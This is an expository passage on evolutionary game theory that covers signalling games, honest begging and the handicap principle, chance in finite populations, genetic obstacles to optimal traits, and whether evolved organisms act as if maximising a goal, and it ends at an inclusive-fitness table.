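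## Which equilibrium does a population reach when there are several?

A population that does settle may have several equilibria it could reach, and proving that each is stable doesn't show which one will evolve. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman (2013) separate the question of why selection doesn't remove a puzzling trait now from the question of how the trait became common. Showing that a trait is an ESS explains why it would last. Biologists often take it to explain the trait's origin too, and Huttegger and Zollman argue that this has misled them about signals between animals.

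### When both sides want the message to get through

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the simplest signalling game in 1969, to explain how signals could get their meanings by convention without an earlier language in which to agree on them. Suppose one monkey sees either a leopard or an eagle and gives one of two calls, A or B. A second monkey hears only the call. It can climb a tree, which is right for leopards, or hide in a bush, which is right for eagles. If it does the right thing both monkeys earn 1, and otherwise both earn 0. When the two predators are equally common, each monkey's average payoff is:

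| | Receiver takes A to mean leopard | Receiver takes A to mean eagle | Receiver ignores calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender calls A for leopards, B for eagles | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sender calls B for leopards, A for eagles | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sender gives the same call for both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, shows that the only strict Nash equilibria in such games are "signalling systems", in which communication is perfect. Here there are two, one for each way of assigning the calls. There are also pooling equilibria, in which the calls carry no information and receivers ignore them. These are not strict, because a player who deviates alone neither gains nor loses.

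Every ESS of this game has perfect communication, which suggests that communication will evolve. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki wrote in 2005 that honest signalling would be expected between animals with identical interests. Under the replicator equation, their prediction holds if the two predators are equally common, because almost every starting population then evolves a signalling system.

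A population may not evolve informative alarm calls if one predator is much more common than the other, as Skyrms explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. Suppose a share *e* of senders call A for leopards and B for eagles, and the rest call A or B at random. A receiver that acts on the calls earns 1 with the informative senders and 0.5 with the rest, so it averages 0.5 + 0.5*e*. If the predators are equally common, a receiver that ignores the calls earns 0.5, so listening is better as soon as any sender is informative. But if 90% of the predators are leopards, a receiver that always climbs a tree, which is the right response to a leopard, earns 0.9. Listening is then better only if more than 80% of senders are informative. Below that level, the listeners die out. Informative senders then have no advantage, because every sender earns 0.9 whatever it calls.

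With three or more states, a population can also stop at partial communication. Suppose there is a third predator, snakes, and a third call, C, and that senders use A for both leopards and eagles and either B or C for snakes. Receivers who hear A have to guess between leopard and eagle, so overall receivers are right two thirds of the time on average. The monkeys would do better if C came to mean "eagle". But if a sender uses C for eagles, receivers respond as if to a snake, and a receiver that takes C to mean "eagle" makes mistakes about snakes. Huttegger and Zollman report that in simulations with three equally likely states, about 5% of starting populations ended with partial communication.

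The two monkeys always get the same payoff, so this is a partnership game and selection never lowers the mean payoff. The populations without perfect communication are on plateaus, where the mean payoff is 0.9 or 2/3 in these examples, below the peak of 1. On a plateau, chance can change the mix of strategies without selection opposing the change. For example, if C falls out of use, giving it a new meaning doesn't lower the payoff. Huttegger accordingly finds that random drift can destabilise partial communication but not perfect communication.

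Mutation can also move a population off a plateau, but doesn't always. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) considers two states of the world, one more common than the other. If senders and receivers mutate at the same rate, almost every population evolves nearly perfect signalling. If senders mutate much more often than receivers, an outcome with almost no communication is asymptotically stable, probably because the mutants keep the signals uninformative.

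### When the sender has a reason to lie

Biologists have been more interested in signals between animals whose interests conflict. Hungry chicks beg for food, but well-fed chicks would like more food too, so biologists need to explain why they don't all beg and why parents respond. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, that signals stay honest because they are costly. Maynard Smith illustrated it in 1991 with the Sir Philip Sidney game.

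Kane and Zollman's *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* uses a version in which a chick is needy with probability *p* and otherwise healthy. A chick that gets food has a fitness of 1. Without food, a needy chick has a fitness of 1 − *a* and a healthy chick 1 − *b*, where *a* is larger than *b*. Begging lowers the chick's fitness by *c*, and giving up the food lowers the parent's by *d*. Because the parent and chick are related, each one's payoff is its own fitness plus *k* times the other's, where *k* is their relatedness.

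Let *k* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.3. When the parent hands over the food, the payoffs change by these amounts, leaving aside the cost of begging:

| | Chick's payoff | Parent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Needy chick | *a* − *kd* = +0.75 | *ka* − *d* = +0.15 |
| Healthy chick | *b* − *kd* = +0.25 | *kb* − *d* = −0.10 |

Parents and chicks are in conflict when a chick is healthy, because it wants food that its parent would rather keep. If begging lowers a chick's payoff by more than 0.25 but less than 0.75, only a needy chick gains enough from being fed to make begging worthwhile. Honest begging is then a strict equilibrium, because a healthy chick would do worse by begging, a needy chick by staying silent, and a parent by feeding silent chicks or refusing those that beg.

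Honest begging is also the only strict equilibrium. There is always a pooling equilibrium in which no chick begs, but it isn't strict, because a parent that would feed beggars then does exactly as well as one that wouldn't. So honest begging is the game's only ESS, in the loose sense that biologists use for games with two roles.

Even if nothing can invade an equilibrium, its basin of attraction (the set of starting populations that end there) can be small. In some of the cases with conflicting interests that Huttegger and Zollman studied, fewer than 20% of random starting populations evolved honest begging under the replicator equation, and pooling was more common.

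The loss of fitness that keeps begging honest is a large part of why honest begging is hard to reach. Suppose that begging lowers a chick's fitness by 0.3, that being fed raises a needy chick's fitness by 0.75, and that some parents feed only beggars while the rest feed nobody. Selection then favours begging only if at least 40% of parents feed beggars. If begging lowers fitness by 0.6, at least 80% must do so. When too few do, begging disappears, and selection no longer favours parents that feed only beggars. Kane and Zollman simulated 1,000 games with randomly chosen values, each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the games, an extremely small share of starting populations reached honest begging, and the share was generally larger when begging lowered fitness less.

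In 1997, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann pointed out that parents and chicks can both do better in a pooling equilibrium than with honest begging. With the numbers above, suppose half of the chicks are needy and begging lowers a chick's payoff by 0.3. Parents who can't tell the chicks apart do best to feed them all. Compared with that outcome, honest begging lowers chicks' payoff by 0.275 on average, because the needy lose 0.3 by begging and the healthy go without food. It also lowers parents' payoff by 0.025. Bergstrom and Lachmann thought it would be odd for evolution to lead from the better state to the worse one.

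### Partly honest begging

If begging lowers a chick's fitness by less than 0.25 in this example, healthy chicks gain by begging too, and perfect honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Some communication can still survive. *The Limits of ESS Methodology* (Huttegger and Zollman, 2010) describes a hybrid equilibrium in which some chicks beg only when needy and others always beg, while some parents feed beggars and others never feed.

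Suppose begging reduces a chick's payoff by 0.1 and a quarter of the chicks are needy. A healthy chick gains 0.25 if begging works, so it breaks even when 40% of parents respond. A parent gains 0.15 by feeding a needy beggar and loses 0.10 by feeding a healthy one, so it breaks even when 40% of beggars are needy. That happens when all the needy chicks and half of the healthy ones beg. Begging then conveys some information about need, with only a small loss to the chick. A begging chick has a 40% chance of being needy, compared with 25% for chicks in general, and a silent chick is certainly healthy.

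This equilibrium isn't strict, so by the theorem about games with separate roles it can't be asymptotically stable under the replicator equation. If more healthy chicks beg, unresponsive parents do better. As responsive parents become rarer, healthy chicks stop benefiting from begging, and honest begging becomes more common again. If only these four strategies are present, the populations circle the equilibrium in closed loops. Nearby populations that include other strategies approach these loops. Huttegger and colleagues report that adding a small amount of mutation makes the corresponding state asymptotically stable. Mutation also makes the model more realistic, so this result strengthens the case for the equilibrium.

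Kane and Zollman then compared the two kinds of communication directly by letting chicks choose between two signals. One reduced fitness more and could support honest begging, while the other reduced it less and could support a hybrid equilibrium. In the vast majority of 1,000 random games, the hybrid equilibrium had the larger basin. Honest begging did better only when both signals reduced fitness by close to the smallest amounts the set-up allowed.

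This is good evidence that a game's only ESS can be an unlikely outcome, but it is weaker evidence about real chicks. Kane and Zollman chose the costs and benefits uniformly at random, and nobody knows whether those of real families are distributed that way. They also left out mutation and chance, and compared costly honest signalling with only one of its rivals. Field studies have often found signals to be less costly than the handicap principle requires, though some have found high costs. Penn and Számadó (2019) reject the principle altogether in *The Handicap Principle*. Nobody has established that hybrid equilibria exist in nature, and researchers could easily mistake them for noisy honest signalling.

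A more recent simulation seems to make a stronger case against honest begging. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of learning agents play the Sidney game for 500 rounds. Signallers most often learned never to signal, and the researchers conclude that the game gives no incentive for honest signalling. But in each run the signaller was either always in need or never in need, so a signal gave the receiver no information. Their argument that signalling never benefits the signaller also holds the receiver's action fixed, even though the point of a signal is to change that action. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the case Maynard Smith had in mind.

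### Why biologists trusted the ESS

Maynard Smith warned in 1982 that biologists would sometimes have to study "change as well as constancy", when a game has no ESS or more than one. He wasn't very worried about games without an ESS, because he knew of no realistic example, though biologists later proposed the side-blotched lizards and the colicin-producing bacteria. He also thought either problem would be obvious to anyone who looked for the ESS.

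The Sidney game, by contrast, has exactly one ESS, so a search for ESSs misses its other outcomes. Populations can remain at or near those outcomes indefinitely, even though they aren't evolutionarily stable. Maynard Smith had set out only to explain how honest signalling could be stable. In 2003, he and David Harper acknowledged that one must also explain why a population would reach honest signalling instead of a pooling equilibrium.

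Biologists have a reasonable defence for looking only for equilibria. They rarely know how a population's size, structure, mutations and environment affected its evolution, so a detailed model of these things might be wrong. An ESS is stable under many different processes, so a biologist can identify one without assuming any particular process.

Huttegger and Zollman accept that this works for stability. But neutrality about the process doesn't help if different processes or starting points lead to different equilibria. *Basins of Attraction*, a paper on how players learn, adds that small differences between learning rules can accumulate when some actions are misleading. Huttegger and Zollman also argue that if a model explains a trait's stability only by making the trait very hard to evolve, it is probably the wrong explanation. They still recommend looking for equilibria first and then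 studying the dynamics.

One weakness of their argument is that a basin's share of random starting populations is not the probability that the trait evolves, because real populations don't start from random mixtures of every strategy. If needy chicks already moved or called differently before begging evolved, for example, parents might have responded from the start, and a small basin would be no obstacle. Even a large basin might not help if the ancestral chicks were silent and their parents unresponsive. The simulations show that the starting point matters, but identifying it requires evidence about ancestors.

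### How chance can choose

In the cases discussed so far, a population's starting point determines which equilibrium it reaches. In a finite population, chance can move it from one equilibrium to another.

In a population of 20, each individual goes left or right. Individuals in a pair earn 3 if both go left, 1 if both go right, and nothing if they go different ways. Everyone going left and everyone going right are both strict equilibria. In an infinite population under the replicator equation, going left spreads only if more than a quarter of the population already does it, so a population where everyone goes right would keep going right forever.

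Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, use a model in which one individual at a time reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. Suppose fitness is 0.9 plus a tenth of the average payoff. If a single mutant goes left, selection works against it and its descendants until there are six of them. They sometimes reach six by luck, and selection then favours them. Overall, they have a 5.7% chance of taking over. A mutation with no effect on fitness would have a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, so selection favours the replacement of right by left even though it opposes the first steps. A single mutant going right has only a 1.0% chance of taking over a population that goes left.

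Nowak and colleagues found the one-third rule for such cases. If selection is weak and the population is large enough, selection favours a new strategy replacing the old one when the new strategy would do better in a population where a third of individuals used it. In the example, when a third go left, going left earns 1 and going right earns 2/3, so going left meets this condition.

The rule also applies to cooperation. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, selection can favour tit-for-tat replacing constant defection if partners play more than three rounds on average, even though constant defection is an ESS in the usual sense. Nowak and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition for finite populations, which requires selection to oppose both a mutant's initial spread and its eventual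 takeover.

The rule requires weak selection. If 200 individuals play the left–right game with the same fitness formula, a single mutant that goes left has about a 0.13% chance of taking over, well below the 0.5% for a neutral mutation. The mutation now has to spread by chance for much longer before selection starts to favor it.

But the population could still spend most of its time going left, because moves in the other direction are even rarer. *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) introduced the concept of stochastic stability for this kind of long-run outcome. Roughly, a state or set of states is stochastically stable if the population continues to spend a substantial share of its time there as random disturbances become very small. The paper showed that this differs both from being an ESS and from attracting nearby populations.

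In the group of 20, if mutations are very rare, nearly everyone goes the same way at almost any given time. The population is 5.8 times as likely to switch from right to left as to switch back, so it goes left about 85% of the time. In the group of 200, the imbalance is far greater, although each switch takes much longer. Stochastic stability and the one-third rule can give different answers in the same population. If two individuals who go left earn 1.5 instead of 3, selection favors going left only when more than 40% of the population does so. With weak selection, a single mutant of either kind is then less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, but the population still spends more time going left than right.

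Long-run averages matter to a biologist only if a population can reach them before its species goes extinct. A large population might take longer than that to switch conventions, in which case its starting point still determines which equilibrium we observe.

Chance can help communication. Huttegger and colleagues report a result by Christina Pawlowitsch on Lewis's game in finite populations under weak selection. For every strategy except the perfect signalling ones, some mutant is more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutation would be. Populations can therefore eventually leave the plateaus of poor communication.

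Chance can even favour communication that isn't an equilibrium. In another game that Huttegger and colleagues discuss, sending a signal doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff and the sender has a reason to lie, so every Nash equilibrium is a pooling equilibrium. With strong selection and very rare mutations, a small population spent 57% of its time signalling perfectly and only 19% at Nash equilibria. A move from pooling to honesty is more likely to succeed than a move from honesty to deception, because the first raises the sender's average payoff from 0.48 to 0.88 and the second raises it only from 0.88 to 1. The effect weakens as the population grows.

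### What "it evolved to signal honestly" requires

If a biologist shows that honest begging is an ESS for some species of bird, she can say that selection would maintain it once it was common. To say that begging evolved to signal need honestly, she also needs a plausible account of how it became common. If begging lowers a chick's payoff by 0.3 in the example above, she has to explain why 40% of parents would respond to begging before it was common, or how chance could have pushed the share of responding parents past 40%.

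She also needs to check that the begging is honest. At a hybrid equilibrium, healthy chicks would sometimes beg and parents would vary in how readily they responded, so she could look for both. A correlation between begging and hunger wouldn't be enough to show honesty, because it exists at both the honest and hybrid equilibria.

Finally, she needs to know why begging spread. On the selected-effect theory, informing parents is a function of begging only if begging spread partly because it informed them. This could be true even at the hybrid equilibrium, since parents would stop responding if beggars were no more likely to be needy than other chicks. But healthy chicks beg there because begging gets them food that their parents would rather keep. It would be more accurate to say of such a population that begging evolved to get food, and that it works because beggars are needy often enough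 for parents to respond.

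## Can genetics stop the best available strategy from evolving?

Most of the models so far assume that offspring play their parent's strategy. In a sexual species, each offspring gets half its genes from each parent, and the combination may give it a trait that neither parent had. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen gave the name "phenotypic gambit" to modelling traits as if each strategy passed unchanged from parent to offspring, and betting that the real genetics would not change the answer. A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour.

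Birch notes in *Fitness maximization* that the vast majority of work in behavioural ecology, including evolutionary game theory, relies on this bet. Biologists need it because nobody knows enough about the genes involved in most traits in most species. Even so, many population geneticists have disliked the bet. *Population Genetics and Sociobiology* (2002) describes a long-running dispute between geneticists such as Marcus Feldman, who insist that biologists can't overlook genetic complexities, and students of social behaviour, whose models assume the simplest possible genetics.

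### When the fittest type doesn't breed true

The bet fails in the textbook case of sickle-cell anaemia. Everyone carries two copies of the gene involved, which has an ordinary version, A, and a sickle version, a. People with two sickle copies (aa) have the anaemia. People with one of each (Aa) don't have it and are resistant to malaria, and people with two ordinary copies (AA) have neither the anaemia nor the resistance. Geneticists call Aa individuals heterozygotes and the other two types homozygotes. Where malaria is common, the heterozygotes are the fittest.

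Suppose the fitnesses are 0.9 for AA, 1 for Aa and 0.2 for aa. If the three types bred true, the heterozygotes (Aa) would take over and everyone would have a fitness of 1. But when two heterozygotes mate, on average half of their offspring are Aa, a quarter are AA and a quarter are aa.

To find where selection leads, we can compare the two versions of the gene. Suppose a share *q* of all copies are a, and people mate at random. A copy of A then finds itself alongside another A with probability 1 − *q* and alongside an a with probability *q*, so its average fitness is

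0.9(1 − *q*) + *q* = 0.9 + 0.1*q*

A copy of a has an average fitness of

(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 1 − 0.8*q*

These are equal when *q* = 1/9. Below that share a spreads, because its bearers are nearly all heterozygotes, and above it a declines, because too many of its copies are in people with anaemia. The table compares some possible populations:

| Share of a | AA (fitness 0.9) | Aa (fitness 1) | aa (fitness 0.2) | Mean fitness |
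|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.900 |
| 1/9 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.911 |
| 0.3 | 49% | 42% | 9% | 0.879 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.775 |

Selection on one gene with constant fitnesses raises the population's mean fitness, here to its maximum, so any change in the share of a would lower the mean. Yet about 80% of the population don't have the best phenotype available. Most of them are ordinary homozygotes who would be better off with resistance to malaria, and about one in 81 people has a severe disease.

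Here the population's mean payoff is at a local optimum, but most individuals are not playing a best response, so showing that a population is at a peak of mean fitness doesn't show that its members are each well adapted. At equilibrium in the Hawk–Dove game, by contrast, every animal plays a best response, but the mean payoff isn't at a local optimum.

Selection can also make resistance to malaria rarer. If a population starts with equal numbers of A and a, half of its members are born resistant. Selection then reduces that share to 20%, while mean fitness rises from 0.775 to 0.911. Birch uses cases like this to argue that claims about a population's mean fitness and claims about each organism's fitness don't imply one another, either at equilibrium or while the population is approaching it.

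The equilibrium satisfies the definitions of game theory if the players are the two versions of the gene. When *a* has a frequency of one ninth, both versions have an average fitness of 0.911, so neither has an advantage over the other, and the mixture is an ESS of the game between the two copies in a body. However, people usually mean something else when they ask whether an organism's traits are the best available. It makes sense to say that *a* persists because it protects heterozygotes against malaria, but it would be odd to say that the anaemia it also causes is for anything.

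### When two genes interact

When fitness depends on a single gene and each genotype's fitness is constant, selection at least takes the population to a peak of mean fitness, but with two genes it may not. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists three negative results that P. A. P. Moran proved in 1964. First, mean fitness depends on more than the frequency of each version of each gene. Second, the population's equilibria don't, in general, correspond to peaks of mean fitness, or even to points where its slope is zero. Third, mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

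A simple case shows how it can fall. Suppose one gene comes in versions A and a, and a second gene, on another chromosome, in versions B and b. An organism's fitness depends only on how many of the two genes it has in two different versions:

- both genes: 1
- one gene: 0.5
- neither gene: 0.6

Suppose at first every egg and sperm carries either AB or ab, in equal numbers. Half the offspring get one of each and so are heterozygous for both genes, and the other half are heterozygous for neither. Their mean fitness is 0.8, and none of them has the worst combination.

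But when the fittest organisms reproduce, they shuffle the two genes, so half of their eggs and sperm carry the new combinations Ab and aB. Many offspring are then heterozygous for only one gene. Mean fitness falls to 0.67 in the next generation, then to 0.654, and settles at 0.65. Throughout, A, a, B and b each make up half of the copies of their gene, so tracking only those shares would show no evolution.

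Each genotype's fitness is constant here, so the fall has a different cause from the one in the Hawk–Dove game, where Hawks lower everyone else's fitness. As Birch explains, selection favours a gene if its present bearers do better than other individuals, regardless of how the gene performs in the new combinations their offspring inherit. The final state is also stable. If chance makes AB and ab a little more common than Ab and aB, mean fitness rises slightly, and then reproduction undoes the change.

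Moran concluded that biologists should give up the picture of a landscape that populations climb. His results show that mean fitness can fall, but not how often it does, and the example above needs very large differences in fitness. A fall in mean fitness isn't necessarily a problem for the gambit, since game theorists don't expect selection to raise it. It is more awkward for them that only a quarter of the population in the example ends up with the best phenotype.

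### Can new mutations remove the obstacle?

The main defence of the gambit is that these obstacles are temporary. In the sickle-cell example, the only versions of the gene are A and a. Suppose a mutation produces a third version that protects against malaria without causing anaemia, so that anyone with at least one copy has a fitness of 1. While this version is rare, people who have it are fitter than the population average of 0.911, so it increases by about 10% per generation. It keeps spreading until nearly everyone has the best phenotype, as the gambit predicts.

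Beginning in 1984, Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman built a general theory on this idea. In their terms, short-term evolution is change in the frequencies of a fixed set of genotypes. Long-term evolution also includes new mutations, which can move a population from one short-term equilibrium to another. *Optimality and Evolutionary Stability under Short-Term and Long-Term Selection* (2010), a chapter by Eshel and Feldman, presents the theory as a way to reconcile genetic models with game theory. Bergman, Eshel and Feldman use the same distinction to discuss how populations could converge to an ESS when several genes affect a trait.

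Peter Hammerstein's 1996 version, the "streetcar theory", compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Genetic details largely determine the temporary stops, and the sickle-cell equilibrium is one of them. The final stop depends mainly on how well the phenotypes do, and Hammerstein argued that it must be a Nash equilibrium.

The argument resembles the proof that a stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, with new mutations as the disturbances. If a population is not at a Nash equilibrium, a mutation that gives its bearers a better phenotype than the average, even when they carry only one copy, would spread. So a stop that no such mutation can disturb must be a Nash equilibrium.

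This argument is sound, but it relies on assumptions that theory can't establish. One is that the right mutation will arise. Suppose a population has 10,000 births per generation and one birth in a billion carries the harmless protective mutation. One such mutation then appears every 100,000 generations on average, and chance eliminates about five in six of them while they are still rare, so the average wait for one that spreads is nearly 600,000 generations. With ten million births per generation, the wait would be under 600 generations.

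Selection must also stay the same until the new mutation arrives. If malaria disappeared first, the mutation would have no advantage. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes Eshel and Feldman's own warning about this. They would expect a population in a newly colonised habitat, for example, to be near a short-term equilibrium rather than a long-term one.

Even if any final stop must be a Nash equilibrium, the population may never reach one, and there may be no final stop. In Rock–Paper–Scissors with losses larger than wins, the only Nash equilibrium is unstable even when every strategy breeds true, and more mutations wouldn't help the population settle there.

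So under the streetcar theory, each individual's phenotype is a best response if the environment stays constant for long enough, the necessary mutations occur, and the population settles permanently. This result is still useful because it gives biologists specific conditions to check. It also means that the best response is due to mutation as well as selection. In the sickle-cell example, selection alone keeps the population at a point where most people lack the best phenotype, and the population needs a mutation to move further.

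### Does the map from genes to traits matter in the long run?

Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, argues that this defence relies too much on hope. The map from genotypes to phenotypes (which combinations of genes produce which traits) can change the course of evolution qualitatively, in ways that a model of phenotypes alone can neither predict nor explain. She concludes that, even in the long run, we shouldn't assume the outcome will match the phenotypic prediction under every genetic system.

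The map makes such a difference in a simple version of Rock–Paper–Scissors where a win adds twice as much to fitness as a loss subtracts. If the strategies breed true, the population spirals in to equal shares of all three, and that mixture is an ESS. Suppose instead that one gene controls the behaviour. Individuals with two copies of version R play Rock, those with two copies of version S play Scissors, and those with one of each play Paper.

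If mating is random, this population can't produce the predicted mixture. When Rock and Scissors players are equally common, half of the population plays Paper. Rock players then earn 0, Paper players 0.125 and Scissors players 0.375. A copy of R is equally likely to be in a Rock player or a Paper player, so it earns 0.0625 on average. A copy of S earns 0.25 on average, so S spreads.

In fact, S has the advantage at every frequency. With a share *q* of R, the difference between the average payoffs of R and S is

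−*q*³ − ½(1 − *q*)³ + ½*q*(1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1)

The last term is positive when *q* is above one half, but it is then smaller than *q*³, so the total is negative throughout. Everyone in the population ends up playing Scissors.

A Rock player in that population would earn 1 from every encounter, while everyone else earns 0. But while R is rare, nearly every copy is paired with a copy of S, and individuals with that pair play Paper, which loses to Scissors. R dies out before enough of its carriers can mate with each other and produce Rock players. So, unlike under the replicator equation, a state can be stable here without being a Nash equilibrium, even though the best response to it is a combination of genes already in the population.

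Hammerstein could reply that this is another temporary stop, because a new mutation that makes its bearer play Rock even in a single copy would spread through the Scissors players. That is a fair reply to this example, but it depends on a particular kind of mutation. Besides allowing the best phenotype to occur, the mutation must produce a phenotype that does well when the mutation first appears, which is almost always in combination with a different allele.

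The final stop is also harder to characterise if it is a mixture of strategies. When everyone has the same phenotype and the same genes, mating doesn't change the population. If the members of a mixture differ genetically, the mixture has to persist even though mating reshuffles their genes every generation. Some gene maps, including this one, can't produce the right proportions at all.

Side-blotched lizards suggest that the problem also arises in real species. When Corl and colleagues replaced the three-version model of throat colour with a two-version one, their simulated populations became far less likely to lose a version. The simulations introduced no new kinds of gene, so they don't test the long-term theory, but they show that a mistake about the gene map can change a prediction over any period a field biologist is likely to care about.

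Birch thinks that biologists can keep the gambit as a way to generate hypotheses, and it has produced many credible ones. But he wouldn't count a hypothesis as knowledge until biologists knew the genetics behind the trait and had checked that the hypothesis was compatible with it. Otherwise, even a true hypothesis might be true only by luck. In his 2015 paper he also suggests that biologists stop looking for a universal principle that selection maximises fitness, and look instead for conditional principles whose conditions they can show were met for particular traits.

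His standard for knowledge may be too strict. If game-theoretic models correctly predicted a certain kind of behaviour in species after species, that would be evidence that genetic obstacles rarely matter for such behaviour, even if nobody had identified any of the genes involved. That evidence wouldn't necessarily apply to other kinds of traits. A single successful prediction would be weak evidence, particularly if the biologist chose the list of available strategies after seeing what the animals do.

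## Do organisms at an equilibrium behave as if they pursued a goal?

If a population settles at an equilibrium and no genetic obstacle interferes, each individual plays a best response to the others. A rational player who cared only about its own payoff would do the same, so evolved organisms seem to behave as if they were trying to get the highest payoff. Biologists often talk this way. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives examples: swallows are said to migrate because they want to escape the cold, and worker honeybees are said to eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead.

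Okasha explains that a honeybee's "goal" here means the evolutionary function of its behaviour, not anything in its nervous system. *Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) defines this practice as modelling something as though it made choices to reach a goal. It is harmless if the organisms behave as an agent with that goal would. Individuals that meet at random often behave as if they were maximising their own payoff, but individuals that interact with relatives usually don't, and finding a goal that fits their behaviour takes some work.

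### The organism or natural selection?

Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two things that biologists treat as agents. The first is an organism. Wilson's review of the book gives the example of a cactus, which we can think of as an agent that uses its spines to survive. The second is natural selection, which we can think of as choosing spiny cacti over smooth ones, as a plant breeder might. Okasha thinks the first way of speaking is often justified and the second tends to cause confusion.

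Paternotte (2020) points out in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* that either selection or the individual organism can seem to maximise something when the other doesn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every defector plays a best response while the mean payoff falls to its minimum. In the sickle-cell example, mean fitness reaches its maximum while most people lack the best phenotype. So evidence that selection maximises some quantity is not evidence that organisms behave as if they were maximising it.

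### What an "as if" claim requires

To test whether organisms behave as if they pursued a goal, we need a goal function, which gives a number to each combination of an individual's own behaviour and everyone else's. We then imagine replacing the organisms with rational players who can choose any available strategy and who each try to maximise their own number. The organisms behave as if they had this goal if the players' Nash equilibria are the same as the states in which selection would leave the population.

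In the Hawk–Dove game, animals at equilibrium behave as if each were trying to maximise its own payoff. Rational players with this goal would each play Hawk a quarter of the time, and selection leads to a population that is one-quarter Hawks. Before equilibrium, while Hawks are still spreading, the animals don't behave as if they had this goal, because most are Doves that would get a higher payoff as Hawks.

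The goal also has to stay the same as the population evolves. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, note that otherwise the claim that organisms behave as if they pursued a goal would be trivial. We could always say that organisms wanted whatever they were doing, and revise the goal when they did something else.

Even when the goal is fixed, other goals would lead to the same behaviour, so an "as if" claim can at best identify a family of goals. Doubling all the payoffs doesn't change what players choose, and neither does adding a bonus that depends only on what the opponent does. For example, if players in the Hawk–Dove game also enjoyed meeting Doves, they would play exactly as before, because they can't affect whom they meet.

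### Grafen's formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen, who named the phenotypic gambit, has tried to prove that selection and goal-directed design go together in general. Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, connects two mathematical objects. One is an equation that George Price published in 1970. In its simplest form it is

*w̄* Δ*p* = Cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ)

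Here *p*ᵢ is the frequency of a gene within individual *i*, *w*ᵢ is its fitness, *w̄* is the mean fitness and Δ*p* is the change in the gene's frequency in the population. A gene becomes more common if its carriers tend to be fitter. The other object is an optimisation problem, which consists of a set of available strategies and a quantity for each individual to maximise.

Grafen proved four links between them:

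- If every individual solves its problem, selection changes no gene's frequency, and no available alternative would spread if someone introduced it.
- If all individuals fall equally short, selection again changes no gene's frequency, but some alternative would spread.
- If some individuals do better than others, each gene's frequency changes according to how well its carriers do.
- If selection changes no gene's frequency and no alternative would spread, every individual is solving its problem.

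The fourth link comes closest to what biologists want, since it goes from facts about genes to a conclusion about design. But it requires that no alternative would spread, which is a much stronger condition than gene frequencies having stopped changing. In the sickle-cell example, gene frequencies stop changing even though a resistant type that bred true would spread. All four links hold, yet the population could stay at that equilibrium for as long as no such type appears.

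Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, are sympathetic to the project but object that the links between selection and optimality hold even when genetic constraints are severe, so the links can't justify expecting organisms to be well adapted. They suggest treating the links as axioms that any good definition of fitness should satisfy. Birch also concludes that the project fails to establish a biologically significant maximisation principle.

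Frequency-dependent selection causes a different problem. The solution to an ordinary optimisation problem doesn't depend on whether others solve theirs. When Hawks are rare, each Dove would do best to become a Hawk, but if all the Doves did so, everyone would do badly. A Nash equilibrium avoids this problem because each individual's behaviour is best given what the others do. Grafen extended his links to social behaviour in 2006 by assuming that the effects of different individuals on someone's fitness add up. Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, object that this rules out social interaction in any broad sense, because what is best for one individual then doesn't depend on what others do.

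Grafen argues that when biologists speak of fitness maximisation, they mean that each organism looks designed to solve a problem, not that some quantity rises as the population evolves. This is a good answer to the objection that mean fitness can fall, as it does when Hawks spread, but it still leaves out how one organism's fitness depends on what others do. In his reply to critics, *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen rejected every charge of serious technical error but admitted some overselling, including of how much organic design the project covers. He left open whether an optimisation problem is the right way to represent design.

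### Helping relatives

"Maximise your own payoff" fails most obviously as a description of social behaviour. Suppose that altruists give up *c* = 1 unit of payoff to give their partner *b* = 3 units, while selfish individuals give nothing. An individual gets 1 unit more by being selfish, whatever its partner does, so rational players who cared only about their own payoff would never help.

Selection can still favour helping if partners are relatives. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely an altruist is than a selfish individual to have an altruistic partner. It is 1/2 for full siblings. The extra help that altruists receive is worth *rb* on average, or 1.5 for full siblings, which is more than the cost of 1. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that altruism spreads when *rb* > *c*, now called Hamilton's rule.

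Hamilton also proposed a goal for the individual. It should behave as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness, which counts its effects on relatives as well as on itself, with each relative weighted by *r*. Okasha and Martens use a simple version, in which an individual maximises its own payoff plus *r* times its partner's. The payoffs to the individual named on the left are then:

| | Own payoff: altruistic partner | Own payoff: selfish partner | Own plus half of partner's: altruistic partner | Own plus half of partner's: selfish partner |
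|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

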